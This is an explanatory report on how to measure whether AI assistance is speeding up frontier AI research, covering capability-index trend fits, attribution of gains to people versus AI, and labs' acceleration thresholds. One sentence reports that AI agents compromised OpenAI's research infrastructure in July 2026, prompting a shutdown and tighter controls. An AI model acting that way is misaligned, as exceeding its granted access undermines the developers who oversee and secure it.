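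Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 150 and benchmark B a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.2. A model that scores 73% on A has an ability of 155, and a model that scores 50% on B has an ability of 160. The second model is five points ahead, although its percentage is lower and the two models took different tests. The two difficulties can be compared because other models took both tests. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program adjusts all the difficulties, slopes and abilities together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

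The zero point and the size of a point on a capability index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index, ECI, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic built its own version, AECI, from about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

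An index still needs hard tests. On benchmark A, a model with an ability of 170 would score 98% and one with an ability of 175 would score 99%, so a few errors in the answer key could hide the five-point difference in ability. When Anthropic first published AECI, most of the company's benchmarks were already below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which made that model's score unusually uncertain.

### Two lines and the ratio of their slopes

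To test for a bend, the evaluator fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date *t*₀:

index score = *p* + *q* × *t* + *r* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

Scores rise by *q* points a year before *t*₀ and by *q* + *r* points a year afterwards, so the slope ratio is (*q* + *r*)/*q*. A ratio of 2 means that scores rise twice as fast after *t*₀ as before. Anthropic fits the lines only to models that beat all its earlier models, using each model's best configuration.

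The result depends heavily on where the evaluator puts the break. Anthropic tried three places in April 2026, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of its chart, gives the slopes in points a year:

| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

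With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so its score alone determines the second slope. The two lines also have to meet at the break, so they can't represent a one-off jump. If one model is unusually good and progress then returns to its old pace, the second slope will at first be steeper.

The choice of the last model can matter as much. On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. They gained 23.2 points a year from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times the earlier rate. If the second period ends instead with Opus 5, released six weeks after Fable 5, its rate falls to 17.5 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate.

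A company's trend can also bend when the industry's doesn't. Epoch's frontier, the best score from any developer, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Opus 4.5 was about four points below that trend line and Fable 5 was half a point above it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had suggested in the spring that Anthropic might simply be catching up, and these scores fit that account. Catching up still requires faster progress for a time, but a company can do it partly by adopting methods its competitors already use.

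The choice of benchmarks also affects whether a bend appears and how large it is. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks than ECI, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Anthropic says benchmark selection is its greatest uncertainty. It removed whole families of benchmarks to see whether the bend persisted. It also refitted the index as of each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It reports that the slope ratio was relatively stable but that the size of the bend varied significantly across these checks.

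### Anthropic's readings in 2026

Anthropic publishes its AECI results in its system cards. The figures in parentheses are 95% intervals, which Anthropic gets by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks.

| Model and date | Result | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | The trend bent upward, but not because of AI |
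| Opus 4.7, 16 April | 1.0 point above the old line | On trend |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | No further acceleration |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Probably no further bend, though the picture is not conclusive |

Anthropic attributed the April bend mainly to advances its staff made without much help from AI. It also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect only help from earlier models. Any contribution from Mythos Preview itself would appear in its successors.

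The Opus 4.7 card measures the jump as a distance from the old trend. A line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model arrived about five months before the old trend would have reached its score. Opus 4.7 was less than one month early. This measure is easier to interpret than a slope ratio because it doesn't assume the faster pace will continue.

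Converting points to months depends on the slope of the old trend line, and estimates of that slope change. Anthropic's first card put the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year, and the Opus 4.7 card, nine days later, put it at 13.6. The change is probably because the company refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. At 15.7 points a year, the same 5.8 points would equal 4.4 months.

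Mythos 5, which the public knows as Fable 5, was the first real check on whether the faster pace would last. Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been even further above the old trend line. Instead, Mythos 5 was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after a one-off jump, and that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

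The scores closely fit a jump. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview, and the old trend line rises 2.3 points in the nine weeks between them. But a doubled pace would have added only 4.7 points, and the intervals on the two scores are about seven and eight points wide. The choice of benchmarks can push both scores up or down together, so their difference is probably more certain than either score. Even so, nine weeks was too short to rule out a doubling.

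Anthropic noted that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, after Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had been on it. Its score was the highest Anthropic had measured, but the company couldn't statistically distinguish it from Mythos 5's score and left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, scores rose by 3.2 points in three and a half months, compared with the 4.0 points expected at the old pace. Anthropic's published scores up to July therefore look more like a jump than a lasting change of slope.

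### Why the test is slow

Suppose a laboratory's models have improved by 13.6 points a year and the pace then doubles. After *t* months, scores are above the old line by

gap = 13.6 × *t*/12

The gap is about 1.1 points after one month, 3.4 after three months and 6.8 after six. The evaluator has to distinguish it from ordinary variation between models, since some are a little better or worse than the trend for reasons unrelated to its pace.

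Epoch's data give an idea of how large those differences are. The scores of its 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Fable 5, have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around a straight-line fit, and the largest deviation is 2.2 points. If AECI scores scatter as much and the pace of progress doubled, a model would be two standard deviations above the old line after about two months. A single model that far above the line could still be a one-off jump, as Mythos Preview seems to have been, so the evaluator needs several models to show that the slope has changed.

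Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 came out over about two years, or roughly one every three months. The table shows how well an evaluator could measure a doubled slope of 27.2 points a year at that release rate, using only models released after the break. The ranges extend two standard errors either way, assuming the old slope is known exactly.

| Models after the break | Time they cover | Range for the new slope | Slope ratio |
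|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 13.6–40.8 | 1.0–3.0 |
| 3 | 6 months | 20.4–34.0 | 1.5–2.5 |
| 4 | 9 months | 22.9–31.5 | 1.7–2.3 |

An evaluator would need about six months of faster progress to be confident that the pace had changed. The margin for the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is about 20 points a year, which is more than the old slope.

Smaller accelerations take much longer to detect. Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's total progress about 18% faster implies a slope of 16 instead of 13.6. Distinguishing the two would take six models over 15 months, and AI's contribution would probably have changed several times by then.

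The contribution lag adds to this delay. If AI begins to double the pace of research in January and the lag is seven months, the first successor to benefit appears in August. The third appears the following February, 13 months after the change began. By then the evaluator is measuring what AI systems did for research in the previous year, and those systems are probably out of date.

Testing unreleased models shortens the delay because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the laboratory to finish safety tests and product work. If the public has seen three models over six months and the laboratory has a fourth that is three months from release, including the fourth narrows the range for the slope ratio from 1.5–2.5 to 1.7–2.3 straight away. METR had access to such models at Anthropic and estimated a slope ratio of 1.9.

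Extra models help much less when they only fill gaps between existing ones. Using five models spread over six months instead of three makes the slope estimate only about 10% more precise. Different versions of the same model also share most of their strengths and weaknesses. In METR's chart, two unreleased models each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) interprets each pair as versions of one pretrained model.

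When dprkay redrew the chart, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the data quite well. METR argues against a jump alone, but this version also has a faster trend. An evaluator with the scores should fit both this version and the two joined lines, because some of the apparent speedup in the joined lines may be due to the jump.

The laboratory should agree in advance which unreleased models count, for example every model above a certain training compute. Otherwise it could include a strong experimental model to show progress or leave one out to hide it. Models could be dated by the end of their training, because release dates distort the slope if the laboratory starts holding its models back for longer.

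### Epoch AI's study of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures, so that its conclusion would not depend on one scale or one choice of break. The measures were ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

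A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on scores that weren't used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early models, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways. One fills in a value for every day between releases, because otherwise a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

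Three of the four measures had accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023. Two separate lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the study is strong evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but not of how fast it will be next year.

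WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that laboratories have not focused on in training. Its scores also start only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a bend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate cover mainly programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

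Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024, both before AI agents could do much research. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September, between these dates, so a fitted break can be several months away from its likely cause. An evaluator who looks for AI's contribution in 2026 should compare the new slope with the one since 2024, because even an unchanged trend would look like an acceleration against the slower pace of 2023.

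### Measures that don't depend on an index

OpenAI now has its own version of the index, OpenAI ECI, so three organisations produce such indices from different sets of benchmarks. Points on one index aren't interchangeable with points on another, but an evaluator can compare whether and when each trend bends.

OpenAI has also published a measure that uses no benchmark questions. It measured the loss (as log-perplexity) of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, before post-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

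This is striking because the trend should normally flatten over time. Under the scaling law, steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by less and less as it approaches its lower limit. But a larger training run or more code in the training data could also have lowered the loss, and OpenAI's own code is a narrow test.

The size of the bend also doesn't carry over to other measures. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's public models stayed close to the 14-point trend or fell slightly below it through July, with no sign of a sevenfold acceleration. Some of the improvement in loss may belong to models released later, and a drop in loss doesn't translate into a fixed number of index points. The 7.1 figure is therefore not an estimate of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving overall.

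Another option is to fix a score and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it, as in the compute-efficiency metric that Chan and colleagues propose. If the required compute falls 2.5-fold in one year and 6.25-fold in the next, the pace of progress has doubled, because 6.25 is 2.5 squared. Halving the compute is the same proportional reduction at any level, so the unit is not arbitrary, but the result may depend on the score chosen.

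This measure shows frontier improvements later. A new method may first be used in a very large model that beats the old score by a wide margin, and the minimum compute for the old score falls only when someone trains a smaller model with the method. Small models can also reach that score through distillation or by training on material close to the benchmark. Tracking the cost in dollars doesn't require the laboratory's compute records, but that cost also changes with chip prices and profit margins.

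### Whether the scales can support a slope ratio

More fundamentally, Gregory Lewis objects that none of these capability scales has equal intervals. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 155 on an index is as large an improvement as the step from 155 to 160. The formula behind the index makes them equal by assumption. A different formula could fit the benchmark scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently.

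Time horizons show how much the choice of scale can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the gain from all earlier AI research combined, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, which is fast but not absurd for that period. A horizon that doubles every seven months has a constant slope when plotted in doublings, but its slope in minutes more than triples each year.

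For a slope ratio, the objection amounts to this:

measured ratio = true ratio × (points per unit of ability after the break / points per unit of ability before it)

If the upper part of the scale gives twice as many points for the same improvement, progress at a constant pace will produce a ratio of 2. But a scale that stretches gradually would bend the trend gradually. Anthropic's scores followed a nearly straight line from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Opus 4.6, so stretching could explain a sudden bend after that only if the stretching began at the same point.

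New benchmarks could cause a sudden change of this kind. Lewis observes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as laboratories began to train models for those skills. The newer tests on Epoch's index separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If that full difference carried over into the index's scale, correcting for it would reduce the 1.9-fold acceleration of 2024 to about 1.3-fold. METR's original suite similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones, so the index and the time horizon could share the same error. WeirdML, a single test without such a switch, showed no bend, which fits Lewis's account and Epoch's equally well.

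The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a ratio of 1.9 as precise, but it doesn't make the trend meaningless. Stretching the scale doesn't change the time between two scores. On Epoch's index, OpenAI took 259 days to get from 150.0 (GPT-5) to 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro), and Anthropic took 197 days to get from 150.0 (Opus 4.5) to 162.5 (Fable 5). Both companies covered almost the same range, so a distorted scale can't explain why Anthropic was faster. Measurement error still could, since the final scores are uncertain by about three points, or two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

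Comparing two companies doesn't show whether both are progressing faster than they used to. The best evidence of a speed-up is agreement between measures that could not share the same flaw. If a capability index and METR's time horizon both bend because of new reasoning tests, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's loss data are more independent because they involve no benchmark questions. When such measures agree that progress has sped up but give very different ratios, the evaluator should accept that it has sped up and treat the amount as unknown.

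Fixing a forecast in advance also helps, because nobody can then choose the break date, the models or the benchmarks after seeing the results. Suppose a laboratory's latest model scores 160. Six months later, a new model would score 166.8 at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, or 173.6 at double that pace. The laboratory and the evaluator could freeze the list of benchmarks and agree to count a score above 170 as faster progress. They would need the scale to choose 170, but a model that passed that threshold would also pass it on any other scale that keeps the models in the same order.

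## Tracing gains in a finished model back to AI work

Even a well-measured bend in the trend does not show what caused it. To learn how much of it came from AI, the evaluator has to list the changes that went into the new model, measure how much each one helped, and identify who or what produced it. People forget details in the months between an idea and a finished model, so the laboratory should start the list before anyone knows which ideas will succeed.

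### The contribution ledger

The laboratory opens a ledger entry as soon as a person or an AI system proposes a change. The entry records separately who or what had the idea, wrote the code and ran the tests, and links to the relevant messages and agent sessions. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so a ledger that recorded only who wrote the code would credit AI with most changes, whoever thought of them.

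After the proxy tests, the laboratory records each change's compute multiplier and its range in the ledger. Once it settles the successor's recipe, it marks which changes are included. It keeps rejected changes in the ledger so that it can calculate how much experiment compute people and AI each used per success.

The table shows an invented ledger for a successor with three new changes.

| Change | Origin | Compute multiplier | Natural logarithm | Share of the gain |
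|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | AI | 1.10 | 0.095 | 23% |
| Optimiser | People | 1.20 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Learning-rate schedule | AI | 1.15 | 0.140 | 33% |
| All three | | 1.518 | 0.417 | 100% |

The separate gains of 10%, 20% and 15% add up to 45%, but together the changes raise effective compute by 51.8%, because multipliers multiply. Their logarithms do add up, so one can divide the total among them:

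AI's share = (ln 1.10 + ln 1.15) / ln 1.518 = 0.235 / 0.417 = 56%

This is AI's share of only the gain from new changes. If the laboratory also quadrupled its training compute, that adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the successor's total growth in effective compute, and AI's share of that total is 0.235/1.804, or 13%.

A ledger of large changes can miss much of AI's contribution if agents mostly make hundreds of small fixes. No proxy test could detect a single fix worth 0.02%. The laboratory can instead group all such fixes from one quarter into a single entry and test them together.

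### Checking the total after training

A data filter's effect is spread over all of a finished model's parameters, so nobody can remove it without training the model again. Few laboratories would repeat a frontier run to settle credit, but they can train smaller proxy models with the old recipe, the successor's recipe, and the successor's recipe minus each change in turn, which makes five recipes for three changes. If the full recipe has a multiplier of 1.45 instead of the expected 1.518, the changes overlap or some of the original measurements were too high.

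The finished model allows another check, this time at full scale. The evaluator extends the old recipe's scaling law to the compute that the real run used and compares the predicted loss with the actual one. With the constants from the earlier example (*E* = 1.70 and *a* = 0.15), a predicted loss of 2.000 and an actual loss of 1.984 give a multiplier of

(0.300 / 0.284)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.44

An error of only 0.005 in the prediction would change this result to 1.29 or 1.61, so we can use it to detect a badly inflated ledger but not a slightly inflated one. The result also covers only the main training run, since post-training isn't meant to lower this loss.

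### Changes that interact

Adding logarithms works only if each change gives the same gain whatever else is in the recipe. Suppose the new optimiser and the new schedule both fix the same instability. The optimiser alone still gives 1.20 and the schedule alone still gives 1.15, but together they give only 1.25, and all three changes give 1.375.

AI's share now depends on the order in which the evaluator adds the changes. If the optimiser is added before the schedule, the schedule contributes a factor of only 1.25/1.20, or 1.04, and AI's share is 43%. In the opposite order, the schedule gets its full 1.15 and AI's share is 74%. Removing one change at a time from the full recipe leaves 31% of the gain unassigned, because it credits the optimiser and the schedule only with what each adds when the other is already present.

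The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every possible order:

credit for change *i* = average over all orders of [ln *m*(*S* and *i*) − ln *m*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of changes that come before change *i* in a given order, and *m* is the multiplier of a recipe with those changes. The credits always add up to the logarithm of the total. In the example, AI's share is 58%.

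A full calculation needs a multiplier for every combination of changes, so three changes require eight recipes and ten require 1,024. An evaluator who only wants to divide the gain between people and AI needs just four: the old recipe, the old recipe with all of AI's changes, the old recipe with all of the people's changes, and the successor's recipe. In the example, AI's two changes contribute 0.235 if added first and 0.136 if added last. The average is 0.186, again 58% of the 0.318 total. The laboratory can use the compute it saves to train each recipe with more seeds.

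The Shapley value's average is a convention, though a sensible one. If an architecture and a kernel are each useless without the other, each gets half the credit, even though removing either one would eliminate the whole gain.

### Changes that people and AI made together

Retraining can't show how to divide the credit for a change between the idea and the code that implements it, because nobody can train a model with the code but without the idea. The evaluator has to choose a rule for dividing the credit, and that choice can affect the result more than any error in the multipliers.

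Suppose the ledger without interactions also records who did what. An agent found, built and tested the data filter by itself. An agent proposed the learning-rate schedule as one of 30 suggestions, and a researcher chose it. A researcher had the idea for the optimiser, and an agent coded and tested it. AI's share is 23% if it gets credit only for what it did alone, 56% if credit goes to whoever had the idea, and 100% if AI gets credit for every change it worked on. A laboratory that reports one of these figures should also report the other two.

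Replaying a disputed case can narrow the range. CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, gives a model the company's codebase, logs, messages and documents as they stood at a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. An evaluator could use the same kind of snapshot to test whether the researcher's choice among the 30 suggestions was necessary. If the agent picks the schedule in eight of ten replays, the researcher added little, and if it never does, the researcher's judgement was essential. The replay should use the model that was available at the time, since a later one may have learned the answer in training.

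### What would have happened without AI

How much AI contributed depends on what people would have done without it. If they would have found the same learning-rate schedule two months later, AI's contribution is those two months, not the whole multiplier of 1.15.

How much a two-month lead helps the successor depends on when the laboratory settles its recipe. If it does so one month after AI finds the schedule, the successor has the schedule only because of AI, but if it does so three months after, people would have found the schedule in time anyway and AI's discovery makes no difference to the successor. With a new recipe every six months and discoveries at random times, a two-month lead matters in one case out of three, so the average contribution is 1.15^(1/3), or about 1.05.

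This calculation leaves out what the researchers did with the time they saved. If they found another improvement, it appears in the ledger as human work, even though AI gave them the time to look for it. That benefit is part of labour uplift, and an evaluator who uses both measures has to avoid counting it twice.

The delay has to be estimated, because nobody observed what would have happened without the AI, but some evidence can improve the estimate. A change would probably have come soon anyway if it was already on a team's list of planned experiments, or if a competitor found it independently a few weeks later. Researchers who have seen a solution tend to find it obvious, so the evaluator should describe only the problem to researchers who haven't seen the solution and ask how long they would expect to need. For a few important changes, the laboratory could have such a team work on the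 problem and measure how long it takes.

AI can contribute a lot even when the pace of progress stays the same, because progress might have slowed without it. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called internal use of recent models a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress, but saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration.

AI's share of progress is different from its share of the acceleration in progress, though the two are easy to confuse. Lorica reports a tentative METR figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic. If AI contributed nothing before the pace of progress doubled, and caused 80% of the increase, it would account for 40% of all current progress.

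### How Anthropic traced its own gains

Anthropic's system cards contain the most detailed public statements by a laboratory about whether its gains came from people or AI. The company has to make this judgement because its safety threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. The threshold isn't based on overall pace because more staff, better tools or more compute could also increase that.

When the capability trend steepened with Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made those advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

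Interviews are a reasonable way to trace a few large advances, especially when the AI systems involved were much weaker than today's. They work less well when AI's help was spread over many small tasks. A researcher whose agent fixed forty bugs may honestly say that AI contributed nothing to the idea, even though the idea might not have been ready in time for the training run without the agent.

Anthropic also checked several reports from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each time, the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was unclear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had reconstructed the whole timeline. Recording each proposal in a ledger on the day it was made would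 have prevented at least some of this confusion.

These follow-ups are good evidence that early enthusiasm leads people to exaggerate AI's role. But Anthropic acknowledges that following up positive claims introduced some selection bias. Such checks can show that AI did less than people believed, but they can't uncover contributions that nobody noticed. The remedy is to examine, just as closely, AI's part in a random sample of the changes credited to people.

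Later cards rely more on general measures than on tracing. In June, Anthropic combined productivity estimates with indicators of AI use and output, most of them unpublished, and judged AI's effect to be "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July, in the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote only "short of". According to both cards, the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. The dropped "well" is weak evidence that AI's contribution was growing, but the September card also suggests that it was. According to that card, Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than earlier ones, partly because of early signs of potential acceleration.

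The September card also says that Anthropic's indicators lag, so the company would struggle to measure very recent acceleration. None of the four cards lists the changes in a model or quantifies AI's share of the gains, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

### Regressing progress on earlier AI use

A laboratory without a ledger can look for a statistical link between its progress and its past use of AI. The usual tool is a *distributed-lag regression*, which lets AI use in each of several earlier months have its own effect:

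*gₜ* = *a* + *b*₀*uₜ* + *b*₁*uₜ*₋₁ + … + *b_K* *uₜ*₋*_K* + *c* × *xₜ* + noise

Here *gₜ* is progress in month *t*, *uₜ* is AI use in that month, and *xₜ* stands for other causes such as experiment compute. The sum of the *b* coefficients is the total effect of one more unit of AI use, and their pattern shows how long the effect takes to appear.

There are far too few models for a regression with lags. Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 give eight observations. With lags from zero to six months, the regression has eight unknowns (seven lag coefficients and a constant) before any other causes are included, so it can fit those observations perfectly whether or not AI had any effect. The laboratory can get monthly data by replacing model scores with the sum of the logarithms of the multipliers it adopts each month, but then it still needs most of the ledger.

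If AI use keeps growing at a steady rate, more data won't show whether its effect is immediate or delayed. For example, if use doubles every two months, today's use is always 11.3 times what it was seven months earlier, so current use and lagged use follow curves of the same shape. An effect with a seven-month lag then fits the data just as well as an immediate one, but the estimated benefit per unit of AI use is 11.3 times as large. Anything else that grew steadily over the same period, such as training compute or the amount of reinforcement learning, could also explain the gains.

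Economists faced the same problem when they studied how long company research takes to produce patents. In 1986 Bronwyn Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman found no strong evidence of a long lag, with most of the effect in about the first year. But a company's research spending changes little from year to year, and they concluded that even their large sample revealed little about timing. Studies of public agricultural research have used lags of decades, because a new crop variety takes years to breed and longer to spread. The right lag depends on the kind of research and the outcome, and researchers often can't estimate it from the data. An AI laboratory can use its own records of when someone proposed a change, when the team adopted it and when the successor finished training to set the lags in the regression instead of estimating them.

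### Comparing teams and losses of access

Sudden changes in access to AI are more informative than steady growth. If some teams get a new model earlier than others, the evaluator can compare how much their results change:

effect = (early teams after − early teams before) − (late teams after − late teams before)

Suppose the early and late teams both used to find changes that raised effective compute by 2% a month. After the early teams get the new model, their changes raise it by 3.5% a month, while the late teams, still using the old model, raise it by 2.5%. The new model's estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.5, or one percentage point a month. Subtracting the late teams' improvement removes the effect of anything that helped both groups, such as a delivery of new chips.

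Unlike the randomised rollout described earlier, this comparison assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the new model. That is doubtful if the laboratory gives new models first to the most eager teams or to those whose work suits AI best. The late teams may also use tools that the early teams built with the new model, which hides part of the model's effect.

When teams get the model, an evaluator should compare them only with teams that don't have it yet. Teams that got it earlier are a poor comparison because they may still be learning to use it. If the early teams' monthly rate rises by another percentage point while the late teams' rate rises by half a point, the estimated effect of access is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points, even though the model helped both groups. If the whole laboratory gets the model within three weeks, no teams without it will be left by the time a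 research idea pays off.

An advantage of studying lost access to a model is that the laboratory usually doesn't choose when it happens. Soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, a government takedown removed it from public use, and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, expected it back within about two weeks. For an AI developer that relied on such a model, two weeks is long enough to see whether researchers launch fewer experiments or take longer to fix bugs, but far too short to measurably affect a successor.

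The drop in output during an outage also understates AI's full contribution. Researchers can switch to an older model, so the drop shows only how much the better model adds over the older one. They also keep using the code and tools that the lost model produced. But people may put off the tasks that suit the model best until it comes back, which makes the loss look larger. The evaluator can check for this by continuing to count output for several weeks after access returns.

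OpenAI published figures on how its chip allocation changed after it restricted work on one model and left others available. On 20 July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter controls. On 7 August, it moved work on its Astra model into higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

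That increase offset about 85% of the decline. The figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the compute in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Neither the drop of more than half in Astra use nor the small drop in the total measures the effect on research, because researchers may learn nearly as much from a chip-hour spent on another model as from one spent on Astra, or much less. To find out, OpenAI would have to follow the displaced projects and compare the multipliers they produced with what their teams had predicted before the restriction.

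The weeks before 7 August are also a poor baseline. Most of the Astra-class runs between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements, so any further fall would be measured from a period that was already unlike normal research.

These figures concern the models that researchers were training, but help from AI agents seems to have grown at the same time. Willison (2026) points to OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily AI spending, which rose from about $150–165 in July to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers got a stronger assistant in the same weeks that they lost some freedom to experiment, and a before-and-after comparison of OpenAI's research output that summer couldn't separate the two effects. The evaluator would need teams that experienced only one of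 the changes, for example researchers who used the new assistant but had never trained Astra-class models.

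## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed: Anthropic in 2026

A company that has promised to act once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount has to decide from uncertain estimates whether that has happened. Anthropic faced this decision in 2026. The company and METR looked at much of the same data and described it differently.

### The three companies' thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. One of its thresholds is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, the doubling is plausibly due to AI automating that research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

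This threshold dates from March 2025, when Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, which was the subject of the February 2026 survey of 16 staff. The upper level was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can make a whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

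Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which the framework does not quantify. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both companies may have changed their wording since 2025.

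| Threshold | What has to happen | Can a company meet it before successors improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Yes, if the company expects the doubling |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a model generation in a fifth of the time | Yes for the agent, no for the speed |
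| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress well above historical rates because of AI | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation of any team that improves AI | Yes |

A doubled pace would meet Anthropic's first condition but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Neither speed-up can be confirmed until successor models are finished, and confirming a doubling takes about six months of new models. The other parts of the thresholds can give an earlier warning, but they depend more on judgement. There is no standard test for a superhuman research scientist, and a company that "expects" faster progress is forecasting its own progress.

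### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. A plot of only Anthropic's public scores would have omitted that model.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

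That comparison differs from the one in the policy, which uses an earlier period as its baseline. Suppose a laboratory used to gain 10 index points a year. Improvements have become harder to find, so without AI it would now gain only 8, but with AI it gains 18. Its progress is 2.25 times as fast as it would be without AI but only 1.8 times as fast as before, so it has passed a factor of two only by the first comparison.

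METR also read a confidential version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this version as less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. From the numbers in this version, METR worked out a speed-up of 1.97 times for one of the company's leading indicators, and argued that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

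METR was right about this. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and none of the methods for measuring acceleration is nearly that precise. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close that guess was to the threshold.

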